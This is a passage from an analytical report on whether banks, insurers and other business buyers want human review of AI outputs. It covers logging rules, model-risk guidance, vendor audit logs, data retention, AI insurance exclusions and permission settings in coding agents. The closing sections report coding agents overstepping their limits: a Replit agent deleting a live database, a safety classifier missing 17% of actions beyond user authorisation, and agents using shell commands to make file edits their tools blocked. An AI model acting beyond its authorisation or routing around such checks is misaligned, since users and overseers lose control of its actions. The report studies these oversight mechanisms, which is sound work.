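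The logs that the laws require may not show this. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, only the logs of remote biometric identification systems must identify the people who verified the results. The article does not explicitly require this for a credit-scoring tool. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, observes that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. The paper argues that such logs are not enough to comply with the Act where people and AI work together, and proposes also recording when someone exercised oversight, who had authority at each stage and who made the final decision. Regulators have not adopted that reading as a general rule.

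Colorado requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years. The statute's examples are version identifiers, lists of changes and documents about measures to reduce risk, all of which describe the software. Fisher Phillips reports that the draft rules also specify who is qualified to conduct the human review and which records an employer must keep to prove it happened. If the final rules include these provisions, buyers will have a stronger reason to ask for a history of each review, though they could still meet much of the requirement with a form.

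Enforcement will affect how much human review features are worth to a buyer. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an official summary of the act, the attorney general enforces the act, which creates no new right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking action, if correction is possible. A lender whose reviewers approve everything may therefore get a chance to retrain them before it faces a penalty.

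## What bank and insurance supervisors expect

Unlike most other buyers of AI tools, banks and insurers face regular examinations by supervisors who ask for documents, so someone outside the company may read an audit trail before anything has gone wrong. Supervisors also publish guidance on how they want firms to manage risk. This guidance is not law, but firms know that examiners are familiar with it.

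### How model risk management works

Model risk management is how banks and insurers inventory, test and challenge the models they rely on. For 15 years American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks trusted models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few people inside the banks questioned those models.

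A bank first makes an inventory of its models, recording enough about each one to understand its risks. It then validates the important ones, normally before first use. The OCC (2011) divided validation into three parts. The bank reviews the model's conceptual soundness, which means checking that its design and assumptions make sense. It also compares the model's predictions with what happened (outcomes analysis) and checks whether the model still works as customers and markets change (ongoing monitoring).

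The guiding principle is "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined in 2011 as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on these parties' incentives, competence and influence.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 100,000 borrowers will default, but 3% do. An analyst who approves one application at a time would probably miss the extra 1,000 defaults, because each file might look reasonable. A validator who compares the whole portfolio with the forecast would see them immediately. But the discovery may change nothing if the validator's bonus rises with the volume of lending, or if the head of lending can ignore the validator's findings.

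Effective challenge is a systemic form of oversight that aims to correct the model rather than individual decisions. A bank that takes it seriously needs test results, version histories and logs it can export.

### Why language models fit poorly

SR 11-7 suits models that turn data into a number. A credit model, for example, estimates the chance of default, and the bank can check that estimate once it learns who repaid. A language model that drafts replies to customer complaints is harder to check, because two quite different replies may both be acceptable and the same complaint may get different wording on different days. Before the bank can measure errors, it has to decide what counts as one and pay someone to look for them.

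Conceptual soundness is harder still to assess, because vendors rarely disclose how their models work. *Control 3.8a*, judeper's guide to governing Microsoft 365 Copilot, notes that a bank can't independently rebuild such a product's model, test how sensitive the results are to its parameters or review its algorithm. The guide recommends that banks limit what staff use the tool for, monitor its outputs and investigate the vendor. It is one person's work and has no official standing, but the problem it describes is real. A bank that can't inspect the model has to rely more on checking its outputs.

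This doesn't require someone to read every output. If 1% of outputs contain an error, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading 300 outputs for ten minutes each takes 50 hours and costs $6,000 at $120 an hour, whereas reading 100,000 outputs for fifteen seconds each costs $50,000 and may catch few errors. The bank can use the sample to estimate how often the tool fails, but errors in the unread outputs will remain. Sampling is also likely to miss rare errors. If one output in 10,000 contains an error, the same sample has only a 3% chance of including any, so a bank worried about a rare but very expensive mistake needs to require approval before the tool acts or set firm limits on what it can do.

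Test results also apply only to the version the bank tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the bank must test again, but it may not know to do so unless the vendor tells it about the change. Model risk managers have a strong reason to want version control. It would let them stay on the old version while they test the new one, and it would let them find out later which version produced a given output.

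Agents make responsibility harder to assign. Under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, each model had an owner and an independent validator. The American Banker article points out that when several agents work on one process, the output of one becomes the input of the next, and a bad decision can spread. Each agent might pass its own tests while the chain fails. In the 2011 guidance, supervisors did ask banks to manage the combined risk of their models, but they assumed banks could list those models and say what each was for.

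### The narrower guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which leaves banks to work out the risks of these tools themselves. Four days before the guidance came out, *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) reported that banks were racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose AI tools.

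Traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI remain covered, so the same analyst may use some tools that are covered and others that are not. For example, a machine-learning model that scores loan applications is in scope, but a language model that summarises the same applications for the analyst is not, even if the analyst gives more attention to the summary than to the score.

The agencies also expect the guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier guidance, in the version published by the FDIC (2024), generally excluded only banks with less than $1 billion. The new guidance may still be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

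The guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner could act if a badly managed model led to unsafe lending.

The Federal Reserve still expects effective challenge from people with expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it adds that the quality of validation depends on its rigour and effectiveness, not on how a bank organises its risk department. That seems sensible for a small team, though it could also help a bank justify having close colleagues of the developers do the checking.

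In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, explains the exclusion by saying that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technology may need a different approach. Bowman expects banks' other risk-management and governance practices to cover generative AI. The American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 was slowing careful use of language models, but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask each bank what its effective challenge is. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance. Banks that remember this may be slow to treat the new text as optional. *Regulatory silence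 on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) likewise argues that banks must still address the risks.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally, and on banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. On 9 July the consulting firm CRA still described the request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and there is no sign that the agencies have issued it since, so its questions are unknown. An earlier request in 2021, described in the CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views*, asked how financial institutions used and controlled AI, what difficulties they met and whether clarification would help. *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026), from the finance industry's open-source foundation,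 FINOS, is optimistic about the exclusion and treats it as an opportunity to comment before the agencies decide.

### Examiners kept asking about AI

By June, despite the exclusion, supervisors had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A month later, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

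The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) then announced a framework for examiners on 4 November. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic tools that SR 26-2 leaves out, and its 16 components include human review, vendor risk, testing, and documentation that an auditor can follow.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's two kinds of human control. A human "in the loop" approves an output or action before the bank uses it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and has the practical ability to intervene. A bank may choose between them based on how serious an error would be, whether it could be reversed and how many actions the system takes. For example, the OCC (2026) says a simple agent that can initiate transactions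 could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. This matches the economic case for requiring human approval only for actions that could cause large losses.

The OCC's framework mostly describes what banks "may" or "could" do, and Morrison Foerster stresses that it sets no supervisory expectations for them. It will probably affect demand indirectly, because a compliance manager who has seen the examiner's list will prefer a tool that already produces the answers. The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and added a note that a human, whom it doesn't name, had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

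A record of human review is worth less to a bank if examiners can ask about review but rarely criticise its absence. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

The agencies' guidance on outside suppliers may affect vendors more than SR 26-2 does. Bowman has called the existing guidance vague, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a proposed replacement in September. In mid-November, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave respondents more time. Banks that buy language models from vendors will need to know how much evidence to demand, and the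 final text could settle that more directly than SR 26-2 does.

### Guidance that covers generative AI

Other financial supervisors' guidance covers generative AI, or at least does not exclude it. In the United States, these supervisors include the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model texts that state insurance regulators can adopt, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. The main examples abroad are the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA.

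| Text | Firms covered | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers in states that adopt it | Adopted by the NAIC in December 2023 | A written AI programme and checks on vendors |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | US brokerage firms | Published December 2025; creates no new duties | Logs, version tracking and human review, as practices to consider |
| PRA's SS1/23 | UK banks with approval to use internal models for capital | In effect since May 2024 | Model inventory and independent validation |
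| OSFI's Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers in Canada | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | Controls over a model's whole life, including AI and vendor models |
| MAS guidelines on AI risk | Financial institutions in Singapore | Proposed November 2025 | AI inventory, risk assessment and human oversight, including for agents |
| EIOPA opinion | EU insurers, through national supervisors | Issued August 2025 | Records, explanations and human oversight |

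FINRA's report comes closest to a list of review features for firms to look for. It suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results. It also warns about AI agents that act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and suggests that firms consider where a person should step in.

In its bulletin, the NAIC expects insurers' contracts with vendors to include audit rights and require cooperation with regulators' inquiries, where such terms are appropriate and available. This gives insurers a reason to negotiate, but a small insurer may find that a large AI company doesn't offer these terms. The bulletin also lets insurers match their controls to the risk, which depends partly on how far humans take part in the final decision. An insurer could therefore add a reviewer and argue for lighter controls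 elsewhere, whether or not the reviewer catches errors. The NAIC's evaluation tool may make that harder, because examiners can compare the insurer's written programme with its answers to questionnaires on how widely it uses AI, how it governs that use and how its high-risk systems work.

EIOPA's opinion interprets insurance law that already applies and focuses on AI systems outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties therefore gives a motor insurer no reason to stop keeping records of how it uses AI to handle claims.

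International banks may find it easier to keep one standard than to relax their controls only in the United States. A bank with a large subsidiary in London or Toronto already has to document its models there, and its vendor may prefer to sell one version of the product everywhere. CRA sees international approaches to AI risk moving further apart, which makes a single standard more expensive if it must satisfy the strictest supervisor. A text shared across countries could help. In *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) invited comments in July on a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The report was due to be final by the end of the year.

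### What banks ask of AI vendors

The actual demands of banks and insurers are harder to find out. The American Banker article reports that most institutions have an AI governance committee, a list of approved tools and a policy against using others. None of these requires a vendor to change its product. The article also asks whether a bank has an auditable inventory of every AI tool in use, whether anyone reviews prompt logs for their context, and whether the bank could name the person accountable for each agent. The author evidently suspects that many banks could not, but gives no count.

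Banks' comments to government are more about what they want from regulators than what they want from vendors. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group for retail banks, responded to a White House request for views on reforming AI regulation, and said it wanted to prevent barriers created by unclear regulation. The response doesn't show whether its members would keep their demands on vendors once the guidance narrowed. Eighty-three percent of its members have more than $10 billion in assets. Banks of that size probably have staff who validate models, and those staff may keep asking vendors for evidence whatever the guidance covers. Smaller banks have less expertise to spare and less power over vendors, so they are more likely to have dropped their demands or never made any.

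Vendors still advertise human review to banks. Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI* describes human-in-the-loop control as essential and claims that the new guidance's principles still apply to agents. This overstates the guidance's scope, since it applies its principles to traditional and non-generative models and leaves banks to govern the rest through their own practices. The advertisement shows that at least one vendor expects banks to pay for human checkpoints, though a company that sells them would probably make similar claims under any rules.

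The period since April is also too short to show whether demand survives without guidance. Less than seven months passed between SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework, and examiners were asking about AI for much of that time. A bank with a one-year contract may not have negotiated with its vendor in that time. Even if every bank had kept its requirements, they might have done so because they expected questions from examiners. A more informative test would compare a bank's current demands for a credit-scoring model, which SR 26-2 covers, with its demands for a language model used in the same lending decisions. If the bank insists on equally good logs and notice of changes for both, it probably wants them for its own reasons.

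## What procurement terms, insurance policies and buyer surveys show

Contracts between AI vendors and their largest customers are mostly private. But vendors publish what their enterprise plans include, and trade publications describe the policies insurers offer. Both give some idea of what business buyers will pay for. Surveys collect answers directly from buyers, though the sponsors usually have a commercial interest in the results.

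### What enterprise plans record

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub all give business customers a log of how employees use their AI products. When OpenAI launched a compliance interface, which lets a customer's software download these records, it said the tool would help customers in finance, healthcare, law and government "comply with logging and audit requirements". Anthropic offers audit logs only on its enterprise plan. Vendors evidently expect large customers to value these records. But an enterprise plan also includes data terms and control over how employees sign in, so its sales don't show how much customers value the log itself.

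| Product | What the main log records | Where the prompts and answers are |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise | Who did what and when, including sign-ins, new chats and file uploads | In a separate part of the compliance interface |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Sign-ins, administrators' changes and conversations | In the log, for people with special permission |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | User, time, application, files opened and model version | In a separate Microsoft compliance tool |
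| GitHub Copilot | Changes to settings and licences, and what agents do on GitHub's website | In a separate data stream, in preview since July 2026 |

The GitHub row hints at real demand. GitHub notes that its audit log leaves out the prompts developers send from their own computers, and that some companies have built their own tools to capture them. Those companies probably want the feature, since they used engineers' time to build it. In July, GitHub (2026) began offering large customers the prompts, responses and tool calls directly, possibly in response to this demand.

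A sample log entry in Anthropic's *Compliance API* documentation shows that a user created a chat at 08:09 on 10 April 2026, and lists the user's email address, IP address and chat ID. It does not include what the user asked, what Claude answered or what anyone did with the answer. Microsoft's record contains more, including each file Copilot opened to write its answer and the model's name and version, which a bank's validators need. But it identifies the messages only by number.

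None of this establishes that anyone read the output. Anthropic lists 645 types of event that its log can record, including a user viewing a chat or a file, but a viewing entry shows only that the user opened it. Other entries do record a judgment, such as an administrator allowing a plugin despite the result of a security scan, or a user dismissing a software vulnerability that Claude had reported, because the product has a button for those decisions. If a bank analyst reads Claude's summary of a loan application and then approves the loan in different software, Claude's log does not record the approval, and the bank must connect the two systems to show what the analyst relied on.

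According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the log also omits sessions of the company's coding agent that run through another firm's cloud platform, and it records most activity only while the customer has it switched on. If an employee deletes a chat, the text is permanently lost, but a record that the chat existed remains. An analyst could therefore erase the evidence for a decision months before anyone questions it, unless the bank had already exported a copy.

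Vendors keep these records for very different lengths of time. Anthropic keeps its activity log for six years. OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, after which customers have only what they have downloaded. A company that had to keep logs for six months, as the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, would need to download OpenAI's logs continuously and pay to store them.

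Enterprise plans also limit who can see or change the records. Only an organisation's primary owner can switch on Anthropic's compliance interface, according to the company's *Access the Compliance API*. On OpenAI's enterprise plan, an administrator can grant access to sign-in logs, but only a workspace owner can let someone read employees' conversations. Administrators also set policies for coding agents. OpenAI logs changes to the policies for its agent, Codex, so an auditor can see who loosened a control. GitHub's *Enterprise administrators* describes similar settings, as well as lists of the outside tools that agents may connect to.

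### Retention terms and the New York Times order

Many buyers who want an audit trail also want the vendor to delete its copy of the records. A lawsuit in 2025 showed why the deletion terms matter. In May, a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had deleted themselves. The newspaper's lawyers argued that the logs could contain copies of its articles. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI took more than three weeks to tell the affected users publicly.

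Whether the order affected a customer depended on their contract. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models under ordinary terms. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention, under which the vendor stores no prompts or answers after processing a request. If a ten-person accounting firm on the Team plan had deleted a client's tax details, OpenAI would still have had to keep them, even though the firm had nothing to do with the dispute. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still holds some data from the preceding months. The order gave cautious buyers a reason to pay for better terms, but it is hard to tell how many did.

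In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic's reason was that attackers can spread misuse over many sessions, so software that checks each request separately may miss it. The newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number.

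OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, promised to keep offering zero retention and previewed an automated system that looks for misuse across requests without showing the content to its staff. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store their conversation data in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped to develop it, and that Anthropic spoke to every American bank classed as important to the global financial system. A public beta opened in November. Automated systems scan the stored conversations and alert the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the alerts contain neither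 prompts nor responses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers.

This episode is better evidence of demand than a survey, because some buyers gave up a product they could have had, and the vendor changed its terms within about three months. But the buyers demanded control over who could see their data. They did want one kind of human review, in which their own staff would examine the security alerts, because strict rules govern who may read material such as privileged legal documents. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they asked for better ways to check Claude's answers. The account is also Anthropic's own, and a company has an incentive to describe such a change as a collaboration rather than a retreat.

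Zero retention removes part of the audit trail, because Anthropic's compliance interface has no transcripts of sessions held under it. Suppose a bank's analyst used Claude under zero retention, and a loan applicant complains four months after being refused. The bank could reconstruct Claude's advice only from its own copy of the session. If the analyst had instead used ordinary chats set to expire after 30 days, the six-year activity log could show when the analyst started the chat, but the text would be gone.

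The vendor could keep nothing and leave the customer to store every conversation, but the customer would then have more personal data to protect and more documents for an opponent's lawyers to demand. According to the newsletter, neither company had said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company. A bank might save only the sessions that led to a lending decision. Someone would then have to judge at the time which sessions mattered, and would probably get some of them wrong.

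### Insurance and the cost of an AI error

An insurance policy that covers AI errors reduces the share of the loss that falls on the buyer (s in the rule for a single review). The buyer then has less reason to pay for checking, unless the insurer requires it or charges less because of it. A policy that excludes AI errors puts the loss back on the buyer, who then has more reason to pay for checking.

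In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. These policies cover bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest exclusion removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising from generative AI. Another removes only the personal and advertising cover, and the third applies to injury or damage from a company's products and finished work. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, the forms define generative AI as any trained machine-based system that can create content, such as text, images or code.

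Verisk's descriptions of the exclusions include no exception for output that a person has checked. If a marketing manager reads and approves an AI-written post that defames a competitor, the company may have no more coverage than if it had published the post unread. The exclusions still strengthen the case for careful reading, because the company now pays for the errors its reviewer misses, but they don't make the sign-off itself more valuable.

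It is not clear how many companies the exclusions affect. In July a Verisk executive who had helped write the forms said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A lawyer in the same article expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would hesitate, because a broad exclusion makes a policy harder to sell. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells cover for the excluded losses, went further and predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

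The insurer Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It removes cover for almost any use of AI, for failing to notice that someone else's material is AI-generated, and for claims about the policyholder's own AI procedures. Having a written review procedure would not restore a firm's cover, and the firm could not claim if someone sued over a flaw in that procedure. Other existing policies may still pay for some losses. The law firm Jones Day (2026) gives the example of an AI logistics platform failing and disrupting a supply chain, which cyber or property insurance might cover.

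Businesses can also buy specialist cover, and insurers vary in how closely they assess customers. AIUC, a startup that Fortune (2025) described as building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, tests a system before insuring it. The tests include thousands of simulated attacks, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. AIUC's first public customer, ElevenLabs, sells AI voices. Testudo covers companies that use other firms' AI tools, including for third parties' financial losses from AI errors, and promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits". Technology companies can add AI cover to a standard policy from insurers such as Hartford or Hiscox without an AI-specific risk assessment. Insurers that don't examine how customers review AI output have no basis for charging careful customers less.

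Leledakis, interviewed in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, had begun to see some insurers look for a human in the loop when AI helps write to clients, and for logs and audits of AI output. But he called the trend "directional rather than formalized". A blog post by the consultancy EPC Group, based on talks with underwriters at six insurers, says that insurers request a list of the places where a human is in the loop in every AI questionnaire. This is weak evidence, since a consultancy may benefit when clients think they need more controls. It is unclear whether any insurer has made human review or logging a condition of payment.

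A questionnaire can matter even without such a condition. If a firm tells its insurer that an employee reads every AI-written letter to clients, and a claim reveals that nobody does, the insurer may refuse to pay, arguing that the firm misled it. Browne Jacobson's *Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance* (2026) predicts disputes of this kind over gaps in logs and ignored alerts, and suggests that policies may come to include promises that an insurer can measure. The firm would then want an audit trail to prove it kept its promises, and would have a reason to promise no more review than it can carry out.

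A premium discount could create demand more directly. If it covered the cost of approving an agent's actions, the approvals would pay for themselves even if they caught nothing. An insurer would offer such a discount only if it believed that approvals reduced claims by at least as much. It can judge this better than any single customer because it sees the losses of many firms, some with reviewers and some without, but there is still little data. Insurance Journal also reports that most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as intellectual property, privacy, discrimination and what companies tell their investors. A person checking an AI tool's output for mistakes would prevent few of those.

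### What buyers tell surveys

Surveys of business buyers appear to contradict each other. Software vendors report that companies want more control over AI agents, while an investor's survey found that companies want AI that works with little supervision.

Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to a company's systems, commissioned a survey of 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Okta's *Survey* (2026) reports that 98% would consider controls on AI agents when renewing software contracts. This includes 59% who said such controls would have a "strong positive influence", 22% who reported a moderate one, and 17% who called them a "significant requirement". Only the last group, about 25 people, came close to saying they would refuse to renew. Okta's summary does not give the full question, and it switches between agent controls in general and Cross App Access,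 a protocol Okta promotes. Most of these controls limit what an agent can reach. They may reduce the need for a person to approve its actions, although respondents also often chose better audit trails as a benefit.

*Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, from the monitoring software company Dynatrace, reports that a human verifies 69% of AI agents' decisions, based on a survey of 919 leaders responsible for such agents. The summary doesn't give the survey question, and it is hard to see how a manager would know the answer. If an agent takes 200 steps and an employee reads the final result, the manager could count that as one verified decision or as 200. In the same survey, 45% named the difficulty of deciding when an agent needs human approval as an obstacle, a finding that is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the respondents.

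Yen (2026) surveyed 123 senior managers and executives with authority to buy, from every major business function, and reported the results in the Fortune article *Your enterprise customers don't know how to buy AI*. They wanted tools that carry out a whole workflow without stopping to wait for a person, and some said earlier tools had failed because they "were not proactive enough". But respondents also compared AI to an intern who needs oversight, and had almost no tolerance for errors in finance, legal work and compliance. The article does not print the survey questions. Yen runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and was advising startup founders on how to sell.

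All three surveys could be accurate, because their respondents had different jobs and answered different questions. A head of security takes the blame if an agent leaks customer data and gains little if the sales team finishes its reports sooner. A head of sales has roughly the opposite incentives. Both may have to agree to a large purchase, and both might accept an agent that acts freely within limits set by an administrator and logs what it does. Nobody would have to approve its actions or read its outputs, so this compromise may create demand for access limits and audit trails but not for permission prompts.

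The same person can also want an agent to act independently on some tasks and wait for approval on others. A finance director might be happy for an agent to chase late invoices unprompted but still insist on approving every payment, as the economic rule would recommend. When a survey asks about "AI agents" in general, the answer depends on which task the respondent has in mind.

A survey's sponsor can get an answer that suits it without falsifying anything, by choosing whom to ask and which options to list. Okta asked security staff to rank the benefits of a security product. In Yen's article, the three things buyers wanted most were connections to their existing systems, initiative and expertise in their field, none of which is a review feature. The survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues asked in more detail how people supervise coding agents, but its respondents use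 the tools and may have no say in which contract their employer signs.

About 70% of respondents to Yen's survey said they don't measure the effect of AI on their business. Buyers who have no figures for a tool's errors can't work out how much a reviewer saves them, so their stated demand for human review may be a poor guide to what they would pay for it.

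## How developers use permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide unusually direct evidence of how much review people want, because the software can record every approval and refusal, and developers can choose how often an agent interrupts them.

### From a prompt for every action to no checks

In the strictest setting, a permission prompt appears before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic calls this setting Manual mode in Claude Code.

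An allow-rule saves the developer from answering the same prompt twice. A rule for *npm test*, for example, lets the agent run a project's tests without asking. But a rule matches a command's wording, and the same wording can have very different effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces a prompt from OpenAI's Codex for a script that replaces one word in one file. The prompt lets the developer approve the script and also stop all future prompts for *sed -i*, a command that can rewrite almost any text file.

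A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a command can reach. The agent can work there without prompts, since its mistakes can damage only what is inside. But tests and builds often need files from outside, so some tools offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, which brings the prompts back. A sandbox can also allow too much access. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. They trace the incident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task.

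Auto mode relies on automated review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so persuasive ones can't influence the decision. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them. Most edits to files inside the project skip the classifier because developers can inspect and reverse them later with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code.

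In early tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had run the agent without checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who had carefully approved every action.

With permission checks off, the agent runs nearly everything immediately. Anthropic calls this bypassing permissions and recommends it only on isolated machines. A few prompts remain, such as one before the agent deletes the user's home directory. Some users evidently found even these too many. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a recent version lets users switch off the home directory prompt too, through a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously".

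Developers can combine these settings. A team might allow test runs, forbid certain deletions, require a prompt before anyone publishes code and leave everything else to the classifier.

### Defaults in four coding agents

The default setting applies to anyone who never opens the settings menu. The table compares Claude Code with Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's code editor, VS Code.

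| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot in VS Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits a project file | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt | No prompt |
| Agent edits a file outside the project | Classifier decides | Blocked | Blocked | No prompt |
| Agent runs a shell command | Classifier checks most commands that can change something | 120 built-in rules | 122 built-in rules | No built-in rules |
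| Sandbox for shell commands | Optional | On, with an option to rerun outside it | Optional | On, with an option to rerun outside it |

The Claude Code column describes November 2026. The other three columns come from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, published in September, and the vendors may have changed their products since. In those three columns, the first two rows cover only the agent's built-in editing tools. If one of these tools blocks a change to a file, the agent can often make the same change with a shell command. The study found this loophole in 77 of its 290 reports.

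When the researchers examined Claude Code, it still asked for permission by default before writing any file. It therefore interrupted users more than Codex and Cursor, two of its main competitors, which already let their agents edit project files freely. This difference may have added to the pressure on Anthropic to change the default.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval during a task, 16 let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 accepted written policies. They found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and concluded that companies had learned from experience that people must stay involved. That argument is weaker now that one of the best-known products leaves most of these safety decisions to a model by default, though users can still add their own approval prompts and blocks.

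### What developers approve and refuse

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. This rate alone doesn't show whether users review the prompts carefully, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them if only one in 1,000 requested actions were harmful.

The trend is a little more worrying. The approval rate rose from Anthropic's earlier figure of 93%, even though allow-rules became more common and should have removed many routine commands from the prompts, leaving a riskier mix. Users may have been paying less attention, but the agent may also have been proposing better commands, and Anthropic may have counted differently.

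Developers' settings are clearer evidence that they wanted fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a program such as Python, which can run almost any code. These appear to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed almost any code to run.

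62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with checks off. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a smaller group of heavy users could account for much of it.

Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves it. The user can approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it but check each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning.

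Developers have good reasons to read a plan more closely than a permission prompt. A plan usually comes once, near the start of a task, and is written in ordinary language. It covers what the software should do, which the developer knows well, and rejecting a bad one can save the developer an hour of wasted work. A permission prompt may be the fortieth of the day and show a long command that is hard to interpret, and refusing it usually prevents no harm.

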